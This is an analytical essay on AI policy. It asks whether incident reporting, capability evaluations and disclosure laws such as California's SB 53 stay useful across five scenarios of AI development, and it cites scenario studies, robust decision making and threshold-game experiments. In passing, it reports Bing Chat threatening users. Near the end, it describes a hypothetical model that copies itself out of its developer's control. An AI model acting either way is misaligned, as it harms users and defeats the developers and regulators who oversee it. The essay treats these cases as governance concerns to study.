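# Whether AI policies that generate information are robust because they reveal which scenario holds

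## What information-generating AI policies are and what makes a policy robust

An information-generating AI policy is a law, rule or public programme whose main direct product is knowledge about AI systems and their effects. Examples include a duty on companies to report accidents and a government institute that tests new models. The category has no sharp boundary, because these policies can also affect behaviour directly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives three goals for having AI developers report safety information. Two of them, wider awareness of risks and a clearer view of the technology for regulators, concern knowledge. The third is that developers who have to report will take more care, so a reporting duty could do some good even if the reports contained nothing unexpected.

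These policies attract attention because governments have to regulate AI without knowing how it will develop, and a measure that suits one future may cause harm in another. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give nonproliferation as an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Keeping powerful AI in few hands might help contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, the same restriction concentrates the market in a few firms and makes other harms worse. Incident reporting, capability evaluations and disclosure duties seem to avoid this problem.

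### The three instruments

Incident reporting concerns AI systems already in use. Wei and Heim, researchers at RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, define incidents as events that harmed, or could have harmed, people, property or the environment. California has required incident reports since January 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to the National Law Review. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives loss of control and malicious misuse as examples. Members of the public can also submit reports, through the portal on Cal OES's *California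 Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but they cannot read other people's. Legislators and the governor receive the contents, possibly with trade secrets redacted, as CalMatters (2025) reported. From 2027, Cal OES will also produce its own report on the incidents.

An official can learn from such reports what has gone wrong, in what kind of use and, if companies report fairly completely, how often. The older method is to collect press stories, as the AI Incident Database does. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the database's contents depend on what journalists thought worth covering.

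A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. Developers test their own models and publish the results in technical reports, and outside groups and government institutes also run tests. METR, an independent evaluator, built RE-Bench to measure how well AI agents do AI research. An agent works on seven machine-learning research problems, and METR compares its results with those of human experts. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, explains that a score of 0 represents the solution the agent starts from and 1 represents a strong reference solution, and that scores above 1 are possible. The best score in the original 2024 paper was 0.75, but that figure is much too old to describe current models. Evaluators can use a test like this to learn how close AI has come to a particular ability, in this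 case automating AI research. Other evaluations cover breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon.

Disclosure duties cover information that only the developer has about what it is building, what its own tests have found and what precautions it takes. Under SB 53, a company must publish a transparency report before it releases a covered model. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the report's contents include the model's intended uses, restrictions on use and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Outsiders may otherwise know nothing about these models. How much anyone learns depends on what the companies choose to write, because the law sets no standard for the published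 disclosures. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that developers need only explain whether and how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The instruments overlap, since a transparency report may include evaluation results. They differ most in timing. An evaluation can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone is harmed, while most incident reports are written afterwards.

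### Five scenarios and one main difference

Testing whether a policy works "however AI develops" requires a list of ways AI might develop. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed one for the Centre for Future Generations. They started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents speed up AI research and development at least threefold, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree on binding limits to AI development. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. They removed combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into scenarios, and revised these with help from 20 outside experts. They considered estimating how likely each scenario was but decided against it.

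The summaries below follow the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, a later report that uses the scenarios to choose policies for Europe.

| Scenario | What happens | The main worry for policymakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plateau | Progress slows as training data runs short and AI agents stay unreliable; open models spread widely | Getting the benefits of wide use while limiting misuse |
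| Big AI | Capabilities keep growing at the current pace, in the hands of a few dominant firms | Concentrated power, dependence on those firms, lost jobs |
| Arms Race | The US and China compete over AI, and safety comes second | Pressure on other countries to join a bloc; dangerous crises |
| Diplomacy | A serious incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, brings governments to negotiate limits | Whether the agreement holds or development continues in secret |
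| Takeoff | AI systems fully automate their own research and development, and the gains compound | Keeping human oversight of systems that people no longer understand |

In the Diplomacy scenario, evidence is part of the cause, so information can do more than reveal which scenario holds. An alarming evaluation result might move the world into Diplomacy from another scenario on the list. The British government's scenarios avoid this complication. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also describes five futures, which combine six critical uncertainties, but it leaves out policy interventions so that officials can test their own against each future.

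Much of the debate relies on only one of the differences in the table, whether progress is slow or fast. The centre classes Plateau and Big AI as slow and the other three scenarios as fast. It also gave illustrative numbers, projecting that RE-Bench scores would rise in steps of roughly 0.05 to 0.1 in the slow scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the fast ones.

The same split divides two well-known groups of writers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems automate AI research. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the two groups wrote with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, sets out what they agree on. Considering only whether progress is slow or fast leaves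 out who controls AI and whether rival states cooperate. Those differences matter because Arms Race and Diplomacy are both fast but call for quite different policies.

### What "scenario-robust" means

A policy is scenario-robust if it helps, or at least does no harm, in every scenario under consideration. Narayanan and Kapoor use nearly this wording when they ask policymakers to prefer policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. This is a low bar, because a useless policy meets it as long as it does no harm. Whether a policy is robust also depends on which scenarios are considered, because someone can always add one in which it backfires.

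Robustness is different from acceptability to people who disagree, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two as separate requirements. For example, a single European capital market would let investors fund AI companies across the EU under one set of rules. The Centre for Future Generations considers this useful in all five scenarios, though less urgent in Plateau, but rates its political prospects as low because governments would have to give up deeply entrenched national rules. Conversely, politicians of every persuasion might accept a law that postponed all decisions on AI for five years pending a review, but that law could be a disaster in Takeoff. Both groups in the *Asterisk* essay support transparency, which directly shows only that it is acceptable to them. Their agreement is also some evidence that transparency is robust, because each group has thought hardest about a different future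 and expects transparency to help in its own.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, judge robustness with a formal method called robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the method as designed for deep uncertainty, where the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. The usual approach is to pick the policy that suits the best available forecast. If the forecast is contested, people argue about it, and if it is wrong, the chosen policy may fail. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) adds that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust.

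In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed plan and use a computer model to simulate it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. They then look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and test it again. To count as robust in this method, a plan has to perform well over a wide range of futures, not just avoid doing harm.

Lempert and colleagues illustrate the method with a water agency in Southern California, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, whose 2005 plan ignored climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 possible futures and counted it as failing if total costs were at least 20 percent above the original best estimate. It failed in about 120, because of a combination of less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and a larger climate effect on imported water than planners expected. RAND then tested a version that kept the same near-term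 investments but had the agency compare projected supply with projected demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap had passed a preset threshold. This version failed in about 30 futures. The agency chose it and added some extra early investment in recycling and water storage, which reduced the failures to 25. The plan won support even from people who doubted climate change.

Two details of this case are relevant to AI policy. The drop from 120 failures to 30 came from monitoring combined with corrective action, and the simulation assumed that the agency would act once the threshold was passed. RAND also found that the agency could remove almost all the vulnerability without monitoring, by making every proposed improvement at the outset. That plan was harder to carry out, whereas monitoring let the agency postpone the difficult measures until it knew whether it needed them.

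The water plan is an instance of adaptive planning, in which people decide in advance what to watch and when to change course. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) explains the parts of such a plan using the Dutch Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands from floods and water shortages. A signpost is something to monitor, such as sea level or how often the storm surge barriers close. A trigger is the value of a signpost that sets off a response. The paper calls the time needed to study, prepare and carry out a response before it has an effect the lead time of the action. A warning also has a lead time, which is the time between a usable warning and the moment when a response no longer helps. A warning is useful only if its lead time is at least as long as that of the response.

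Haasnoot and colleagues want signposts to be measurable, timely and reliable, with few false or missed alarms. They also want signposts to convince the people responsible and to connect to institutions that can act. These aims can conflict. Signposts close to the source of change, such as global temperature, tend to give earlier signals than those that track damage, such as flood losses, but the damage signposts may persuade more people. Capability evaluations and incident reports seem to differ in roughly the same way, with evaluations tending to give earlier signals and incident reports perhaps persuading more people.

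### The weak and the strong claim

The weak claim for information-generating policies is that they help in every scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor call better transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk, and the joint essay in Asterisk describes transparency about AI development as "broadly beneficial in a variety of worldviews". A working group that advised California's governor took a similar position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), after comparing AI with the internet, consumer products and energy. None of this implies that information-generating policies are more robust than others. Narayanan and Kapoor include adverse-event reporting among the policies they expect to help whatever happens, alongside defences against known risks and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.

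The strongest version of the claim is that information-generating policies are uniquely robust because they also show which scenario holds. The joint essay doesn't go that far, but its conclusion supports part of the argument. The two groups say it is important to tell their futures apart, and they call for metrics that would do so before either arrives. The rest of the argument comes from the observation about nonproliferation that some policies help in one future and do harm in another. A government that knew which future it was in could adopt such a policy only when it would help. To know this, it would need diagnostic findings, meaning findings much more likely in one scenario than in another, while it still had the time and power to respond. Better cyber defences may well help in all five scenarios too, but installing them tells a government little about which one it is in.

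## The case that learning which scenario holds helps in every scenario

No single writer makes the whole argument for the strong claim, but several supply parts of it. Narayanan and Kapoor, the joint essay in Asterisk and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* have already come up. Two other sources matter as much. One is *Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. The other is Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and who set out her view for a US Senate subcommittee in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024). Put together, the argument runs like this:

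1. Nobody can reliably say which scenario AI development will follow, or give well-founded odds. Narayanan and Kapoor supply the point about odds, and Toner stresses the uncertainty.
2. Some policies help in one scenario and do harm in another, so adopting one of them now is a gamble. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is nonproliferation.
3. A government in this position should prefer scenario-robust policies. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's robustness requirement.
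4. Information-generating policies meet the requirement. The joint essay and *Radical Optionality* both defend this, and the California working group comes close to it.
5. The findings will show which scenario holds while there is still time to respond. The joint essay's authors hope to develop metrics that would do this.
6. A government that knows which scenario it is in, and can still act, will choose better policies. Toner and Winter and Bullock rely on this.
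7. No other robust policy also shows which scenario holds. None of these writers says so, but the word "uniquely" in the strong claim depends on it.

The weak claim needs only the fourth premise. The last three turn it into the strong one.

### Why not estimate the odds?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the probabilities of AI scenarios have no sound basis, so analysts can't use them to choose the policy with the best expected result, which is the obvious alternative to looking for robust policies. To calculate a policy's expected result, an analyst multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products. A car insurer can estimate probabilities by counting past accidents, and a poker player can work them out from the rules. There is no record of events similar to an AI catastrophe and no precise model of one, so a forecaster's figure is a personal judgment, and these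 judgments often differ by orders of magnitude.

Differences that large can reverse the answer. Suppose a restriction does 1 unit of harm to society and would prevent a catastrophe that does 1,000. A forecaster who puts the catastrophe at 1 percent expects the restriction to prevent 10 units of harm and supports it. Another who puts it at 0.01 percent expects it to prevent 0.1 and opposes it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even the direction of a policy's effect can be uncertain, because restricting AI might make a catastrophe more likely. The answer also depends on values, since someone who counts all the people who would never be born can treat extinction as a harm so large that it outweighs everything else in the calculation.

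They also object on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop certain models limits freedom in this way, while paying for better defences doesn't, and it is unclear how to quantify that difference in a cost-benefit analysis. In their experience, many scholars who opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill did so because they didn't share its premises and thought the government was overstepping.

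"AI as Normal Technology" rejects probabilities but still relies on rough ones. It describes AI as a normal technology as a median expectation, which is a rough probability judgment, and anyone who tests a policy for robustness has to decide which scenarios are likely enough to include. But a robustness test requires much less than a cost-benefit analysis, because an official can take a scenario seriously without settling whether its probability is 1 percent or 20 percent.

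If the odds are unknowable for now, evidence that narrows them becomes valuable to everyone, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to seek it instead of leaving it to experts. They recommend paying for research on neglected questions, such as how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, about which people know very little. They also want research groups with opposed worldviews to run studies together, and regulators to monitor AI in use, by legal requirement if necessary. Earlier in their essay, they show why monitoring matters with the example of a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic, which looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They also ask policymakers to tell researchers what kind of evidence would help. Several official bodies have done so by endorsing the idea of marginal risk, under which researchers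 compare the dangers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of proprietary ones.

Their broadest recommendation is to treat evidence gathering as a "first-rate goal". Officials would judge every AI policy by its effect on what people can learn, as well as by its benefits and risks. Considering that effect doesn't always favour one side of a policy debate. Open-weight models let more researchers study risks, but a company that keeps its model on its own servers may find it easier to watch how people use it.

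### Why opponents could sign the same list

In Asterisk, all six authors go beyond general support for openness and agree on specific policies. They want the law to make frontier developers disclose their safety measures. They also want developers to explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe, and independent auditors to check those systems during and at the end of training. Whistleblowers and outside researchers, they say, should have legal protection. They want governments to employ people with the technical skill to follow AI's progress and its spread through the economy, test models where national security is at stake, and coordinate defences that someone other than an AI company has to put in place.

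OpenAI and Anthropic openly plan to automate their own research. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect this to set off a sharp acceleration, often called an intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold progress back. All five agree that rapid gains in secret would be dangerous, possibly catastrophic, so they want the public to learn quickly about capability trends, the rules companies try to instil in their models, methods of control and safety incidents. Of their points of agreement, this one bears most directly on telling scenarios apart.

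People who disagree so much about the long run could sign this list for several reasons. It doesn't commit them to a particular response once the information arrives, and in 2025 their forecasts for the next few years largely overlapped. Each side also has its own use for the results. The *AI 2027* group wants a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI starts improving itself, so data on automated research would test their view.

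The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, it looked for measures that would have some benefit even if fully automated AI research proved unlikely, and that would not delay the spread of existing AI much. It found 23, starting with transparency about AI research inside companies.

All this is good evidence for the weak claim, though the joint essay doesn't account for the harm that disclosing trade secrets can do to companies. In their own essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that policymakers must balance the interests of industry against those of outsiders, but they treat this as mostly separate from the dispute about which future is coming. That seems right, because a company that dislikes disclosure will probably dislike it in every scenario.

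### Collecting information before deciding how to regulate

Winter and Bullock add a plan for what a government should do while it doesn't know which scenario holds. They start from four assumptions. The first is that there is a real chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. The second is that its capabilities, its benefits and risks, and how society should manage them are all profoundly uncertain. The third is that a technology with that much impact and with military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that the institutions to provide this oversight take years to build, so a government that waits for transformative AI to appear will be too late. A preview version of the essay also assumed that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. The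 published version leaves this out, which makes the argument easier for a pessimist to accept.

Winter and Bullock's strategy is to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well. Powers to collect information are a top priority, and they come in two kinds. Transparency requirements make companies publish information, so that academics and civil society can help analyse it. Reporting requirements make companies send it to a government agency, which can receive trade secrets and technical details too dangerous to publish. The agency needs to start early because handling such material takes practice. If it waited until transformative AI arrived, it would understand and protect the reports less well. Audits, whistleblower protections, government testing of models and the hiring of experts come next.

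California's SB 1047 illustrates the case for learning before setting fixed rules. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Had the bill become law, legislators would have needed to pass another to correct the threshold, whereas a regulator with the power to update definitions could have done it much faster.

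They argue that collecting information places very little burden on companies. Under a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed during the Biden administration, about five companies would have had to send one email every few months. The companies asked for changes to the details but accepted the basic idea. The government nevertheless abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

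The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is the spending. They say governments should put almost unlimited money and effort into preparation, because even a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost many times over. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this type of calculation, so nobody can consistently base the argument on both the calculation and their work. Cheap reporting duties can be justified without the 5 percent figure, but almost unlimited spending probably can't.

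Winter and Bullock acknowledge that most of their measures will turn out to have been redundant if AI progress stops well short of transformative systems. The government will then have wasted some money but done little harm, which barely meets the robustness requirement. They also acknowledge that if dangerous transformative AI is imminent, preparation will not be enough and the government may need to regulate directly. They expect a prepared government to do better than an unprepared one even if, as former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts, the United States suddenly takes over AI development in a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

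Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that a government with more capacity to intervene will intervene too readily, and they rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also point out that the powers they recommend, such as receiving reports and testing models, are hard to abuse.

### Learning as part of governing

*The California Report* calls the same idea "evidence-generating policy". Newsom requested the report in September 2024, and the working group began with the problem that scientists still lacked rigorous ways to evaluate AI. It couldn't wait for better science, because early decisions about a technology are often hard to reverse, as the history of the internet shows. The group therefore drew on a wide range of evidence, including simulations and historical cases, and recommended rules that would let later policymakers decide with better evidence. Under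 its "trust but verify" approach, companies publish information about their systems, and outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers help others check it.

The working group also said more than most about what happens after a report arrives. It argued that even perfectly designed safety rules will not prevent every harm, so officials need an adverse event reporting system to learn what goes wrong after a model's release. Existing regulators may have the legal power to deal with some of the problems reported, and a review of their powers can identify any gaps.

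In her 2024 TED talk, *How to Govern AI*, Toner argued that AI is hard to predict because experts don't agree on what intelligence is, and so they have very different expectations of what the technology will do and how fast it will develop. She contrasted them with the Wright brothers, who knew what it meant to fly before they knew how to build a plane. She concluded that governments have to act without waiting for clarity. According to OODA Loop, she also used the talk to call for companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they manage risks, for outside auditors, and for incident reporting similar to what follows a plane crash.

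In her Senate testimony, Toner said that she did not know how long there was to prepare for smarter-than-human AI, and that "wait and see" was inadequate because companies were already deploying systems that nobody fully understood. She said transparency requirements would put lawmakers in a better position to "notice and respond" to progress. She called this a prerequisite for adaptive policy, so it may not be enough by itself, and she separately asked Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce quickly or slowly as needed. A year later, in Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025), she listed questions that Congress has the power to ask AI companies, including how fast their systems are improving, which is close to asking whether a slow or a fast scenario holds.

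The basic proposal predates ChatGPT. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone, 2021) blamed many failures of AI policy on a lack of detailed and timely information, and proposed that governments measure AI's capabilities and effects themselves so that they could intervene earlier. Later writers added the link to uncertainty about which future is coming.

### How information differs from a hedge

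A hedge limits the damage if a particular thing goes wrong. Stronger cyber defences, for example, limit the harm from attacks, but they don't help a government decide whether to let companies release powerful open-weight models.

A report on AI progress doesn't stop attacks, but it can improve any later decision whose best answer depends on the scenario. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting open-weight models for now, because wide access helps if AI is a normal technology, but they accept that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes, which requires noticing the change. Evidence of that change would also bear on whether to negotiate limits with other countries and how quickly to prepare for job losses. It might even improve decisions that nobody has thought of yet, whereas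 policymakers have to choose a hedge with a particular danger in mind.

This difference is real, but it doesn't show that information is worth more than a hedge. A finding has this kind of value only if it would change a decision, while a hedge works without anyone making a further decision.

Policies that aren't meant to generate information may also help people learn. The joint essay supports the spread of AI through the economy partly because using AI teaches people about its strengths and weaknesses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, groups transparency laws and data on jobs with export controls on chips, as measures that either preserve options or give the world a better view of what is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor reject export controls, which they count as nonproliferation. So people disagree about which policies keep options open, and transparency has much wider support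 than the rest of Amodei's list.

### What the strong claim assumes

Findings can show which scenario holds only if they are diagnostic, and some of the people who argue for collecting them doubt that they will be. Narayanan and Kapoor think that evidence can reduce uncertainty but is unlikely to resolve differences between worldviews. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes a similar problem at a July 2025 workshop on automated AI research. People who expected fast progress and people who expected a plateau both had ready explanations for evidence against their views. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for instance, one side saw a deep limitation and the other saw poor software that engineers would soon fix. The workshop's participants still thought better indicators would be highly valuable. This supports the view that information helps people make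 somewhat better decisions, which is a weaker claim than that it shows them which scenario they are in.

Governments also need enough lead time to act on what they learn. Toner and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI research accelerates enormously inside a company, with few outward signs until the resulting systems suddenly have a very large effect. The clearest test results may also come late, because the most informative tasks, such as setting the direction of a research programme, are among the last that AI systems would master. But systems that excel at AI research might need a lot of new data and trial and error before they could do much in other fields, which would give governments time to respond. Lead time is still likely to be shortest in Takeoff, where a warning would matter most, and this is a problem for the strong claim. Governments would have years to respond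 in Plateau, but the news would be much less urgent.

Finally, learning which scenario holds helps only if someone can act on it. Winter and Bullock want agencies to have flexible legal powers as well as information, but they leave broader emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them. They admit that in a genuine emergency a government might need to take the actions they fear, such as forcing a company to modify a model. If it lacked those powers when the warning came, it might have to ask legislators for them, and by their count the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

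## The case that information without power to act buys little

Critics of information-generating policy worry that a government may learn something important and be unable to act on it. They make four arguments, though hardly any of them makes all four. Several of them support disclosure and testing, and object mainly to how much others expect from these policies.

### Findings that change no decision

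Information helps a decision-maker only if it might lead them to choose differently. Suppose an evaluation shows that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the company has already decided to release the model and nobody has the legal power to stop it, the evaluation had no value as a guide to that decision, however accurate it was.

Organisations sometimes do nothing even when the harm is public. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to real AI incidents, has a category for avoidance and denial. It includes cases where the company or agency responsible publicly rejects blame, denies that any harm occurred or refuses to correct anything. This category appears 288 times across three datasets.

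A "warning shot", meaning a limited disaster, may not persuade AI developers to slow down, as many people hope it would. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason, using a mathematical model of a race to build human-level AI. A catastrophe harms a developer just as much if a rival causes it, so this harm cancels out when the developer compares leading the race with following. A warning shot can therefore convince everyone that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, yet have almost no effect on the race. It can even speed the race up if each developer trusts itself more than its rivals. In the model, a warning shot matters only if it leads to changes in what developers stand to gain or lose, such as new legal liability.

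The best reply is that information can help create the power to act on it, for example by shifting public opinion. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews studies in which support for regulation tended to rise when people learned about specific risks. A seven-country survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found more support among people who know more about AI and among those who consider it very risky, though a survey can't show that knowledge caused the support. The same survey found that even the less popular ways of regulating AI scored above the midpoint of the scale. Support is already broad, so a lack of it may not be what prevents action.

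Information could also help people coordinate. People who all want to avoid a disaster may fail to cooperate because they don't know how much effort it will take, and a good warning could fix that. Economists have tested this in the laboratory.

### Experiments on where disaster begins

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg had 500 students play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

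In one version, players knew the group needed exactly 150 chips. In the others, they knew only a range, always centred on 150, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number afterwards.

| Chips needed | Result in ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | Eight avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145–155 | Four avoided it for certain; the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
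| 140–160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | One group cut the risk to 93%; the others had no chance | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, where the theory predicts it would. An expensive chip cost €1 and returned €0.05 to its buyer, so the net cost was €0.95. If the threshold is exact and everyone else does their share, a player who skips one chip loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 20 and the group is aiming for the top, skipping one chip raises the risk of disaster by only one in twenty. The expected loss is then €0.75, so a selfish player skips the chip. The expected loss equals the chip's net cost when the range is about 15.8 chips wide (15 divided by 0.95).

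Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be had no such effect. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) made the loss a random amount between €10 and €20 but kept the threshold at exactly 150, and all ten groups avoided disaster. By analogy, an evaluation that shows how close AI is to a dangerous ability might encourage more cooperation than an incident report that shows how much damage a system did.

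In these games the players had the same information throughout, whereas a real warning arrives after people have got used to not cooperating. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested the effect of a late warning on 240 people in groups of six. Each player could contribute up to $40 over ten rounds, and the group's target could be anything from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that the target was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. The wide warning made no significant difference to later contributions, while the narrow one raised them to about the level of groups that had known the target all along. If the target had been $120, 70 percent of the groups with the narrow warning would have met it, compared with 30 percent of those with no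 warning, but with ten groups in each condition that difference was not statistically significant. Only 20 percent of the groups with the narrow warning gave the $132 needed to be certain of meeting the target.

Barrett and Dannenberg didn't tell their players that the game was about climate change, and they think the results apply to other dangerous thresholds, such as the amount of debris that would make an orbit unusable. AI is a harder case, partly because the players knew the threshold's possible range and the odds, and there are no agreed figures for AI. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did particularly badly when they didn't know the odds. An AI developer that holds back may also give up a fortune or a military advantage, while a player could save only a few euros by not contributing. In a scenario such as Big AI, where power gradually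 concentrates in a few firms, there may be no single threshold.

These differences mostly suggest that real warnings about AI would work less well than the warnings in the laboratory. But governments, unlike the players, can punish those who don't cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this for the climate, because they doubt that science can locate the threshold precisely enough or soon enough. Their model is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay out. So the reply holds for very precise warnings, but for vaguer ones the critics are probably right that someone has to supply the power to act separately.

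### Asking for evidence as a way to wait

Collecting evidence gives a government an excuse to delay other action. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examine this problem in the most detail in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They describe a loose coalition that opposes strong AI rules until there is compelling evidence of harm. The coalition includes Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 with a call for risk management based on "science and fact", and Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose acting on speculative estimates of risk.

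Casper and colleagues' first objection is that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that waits for it will systematically neglect some risks. Much of the evidence comes from companies that choose what to reveal. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. Training a model not to insult a group of people is fairly easy, but detecting subtler prejudice in its associations is much harder. Finally, the record of past events leaves out failures that have not happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and this record helped engineers disregard the warnings.

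The other biases concern the researchers. They come from a narrow range of countries and backgrounds, and a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that the values expressed in them were overwhelmingly about performance. Most computer science professors have worked for or taken money from large technology companies. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had commercial ties that the article didn't disclose.

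Delaying legislation can also prolong the wait for evidence. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because a court may later read the documents. Unless the law requires companies to record risks, the evidence that legislators are waiting for may never exist, and they will keep waiting because they don't have it. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries exploited this for decades by telling governments that the science was too uncertain to justify action.

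Casper and colleagues nevertheless favor information policy, and their reasoning is the best reply to the argument against it. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. A government that knows too little may have a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but it has reason to adopt process rules at once because they are how it learns more. The paper proposes 15 goals for such rules. For example, developers would register their most advanced models with the government even if they never released them, report how much computing power they use and where, and document whether they have a way to shut their systems down. As of February 2025, the EU had fully met nine of the 15 goals and the United States one, although California has since added several through SB 53.

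One of the goals comes close to providing power to act on information. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with its competitors', so a company that had ignored a known danger would be more likely to lose a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues expect this to make developers more careful even if no regulator reads the documents.

The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) makes the same reply more bluntly. It argues that even if today's safety tests were junk, this would be an argument only against substantive requirements, and that anyone who says more information is needed should want to start collecting it immediately. It adds that people can sometimes predict a disaster without statistics on earlier ones, as geologists did with Mount St. Helens, which had not erupted for over a century.

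The reply doesn't remove the risk of delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may produce useless or harmful policies and waiting may leave society exposed. According to the report, the new reporting rules are too recent for anyone to know how useful they are. A government that studies AI for two years before regulating it probably loses little in Plateau, but in Takeoff it may lose its only chance to act. A reporting duty is therefore scenario-robust only if legislators don't treat it as a reason to put off other decisions, and none of Casper and colleagues' 15 goals prevents them from doing so.

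More information can also increase the influence of the companies that supply it. Regulated firms can gain control of decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit, which researchers call information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed AI rules, found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law than other commenters did. Officials who consult widely can therefore probably limit the problem.

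### Nobody knows what the others will do

Organisations with the power to respond to a clear warning may still get in each other's way. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI governance concentrates on preventing disasters and neglects what happens when prevention fails. The leading companies have set triggers for their own conduct, but cloud providers, infrastructure operators and regulators have no shared plan for what to do once a trigger fires.

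One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, and nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Another is a cyberattack that spreads to the safety systems of a biology laboratory. No organisation has authority over every part of such a crisis, and the people in charge of each part might not discuss it with one another until it is under way.

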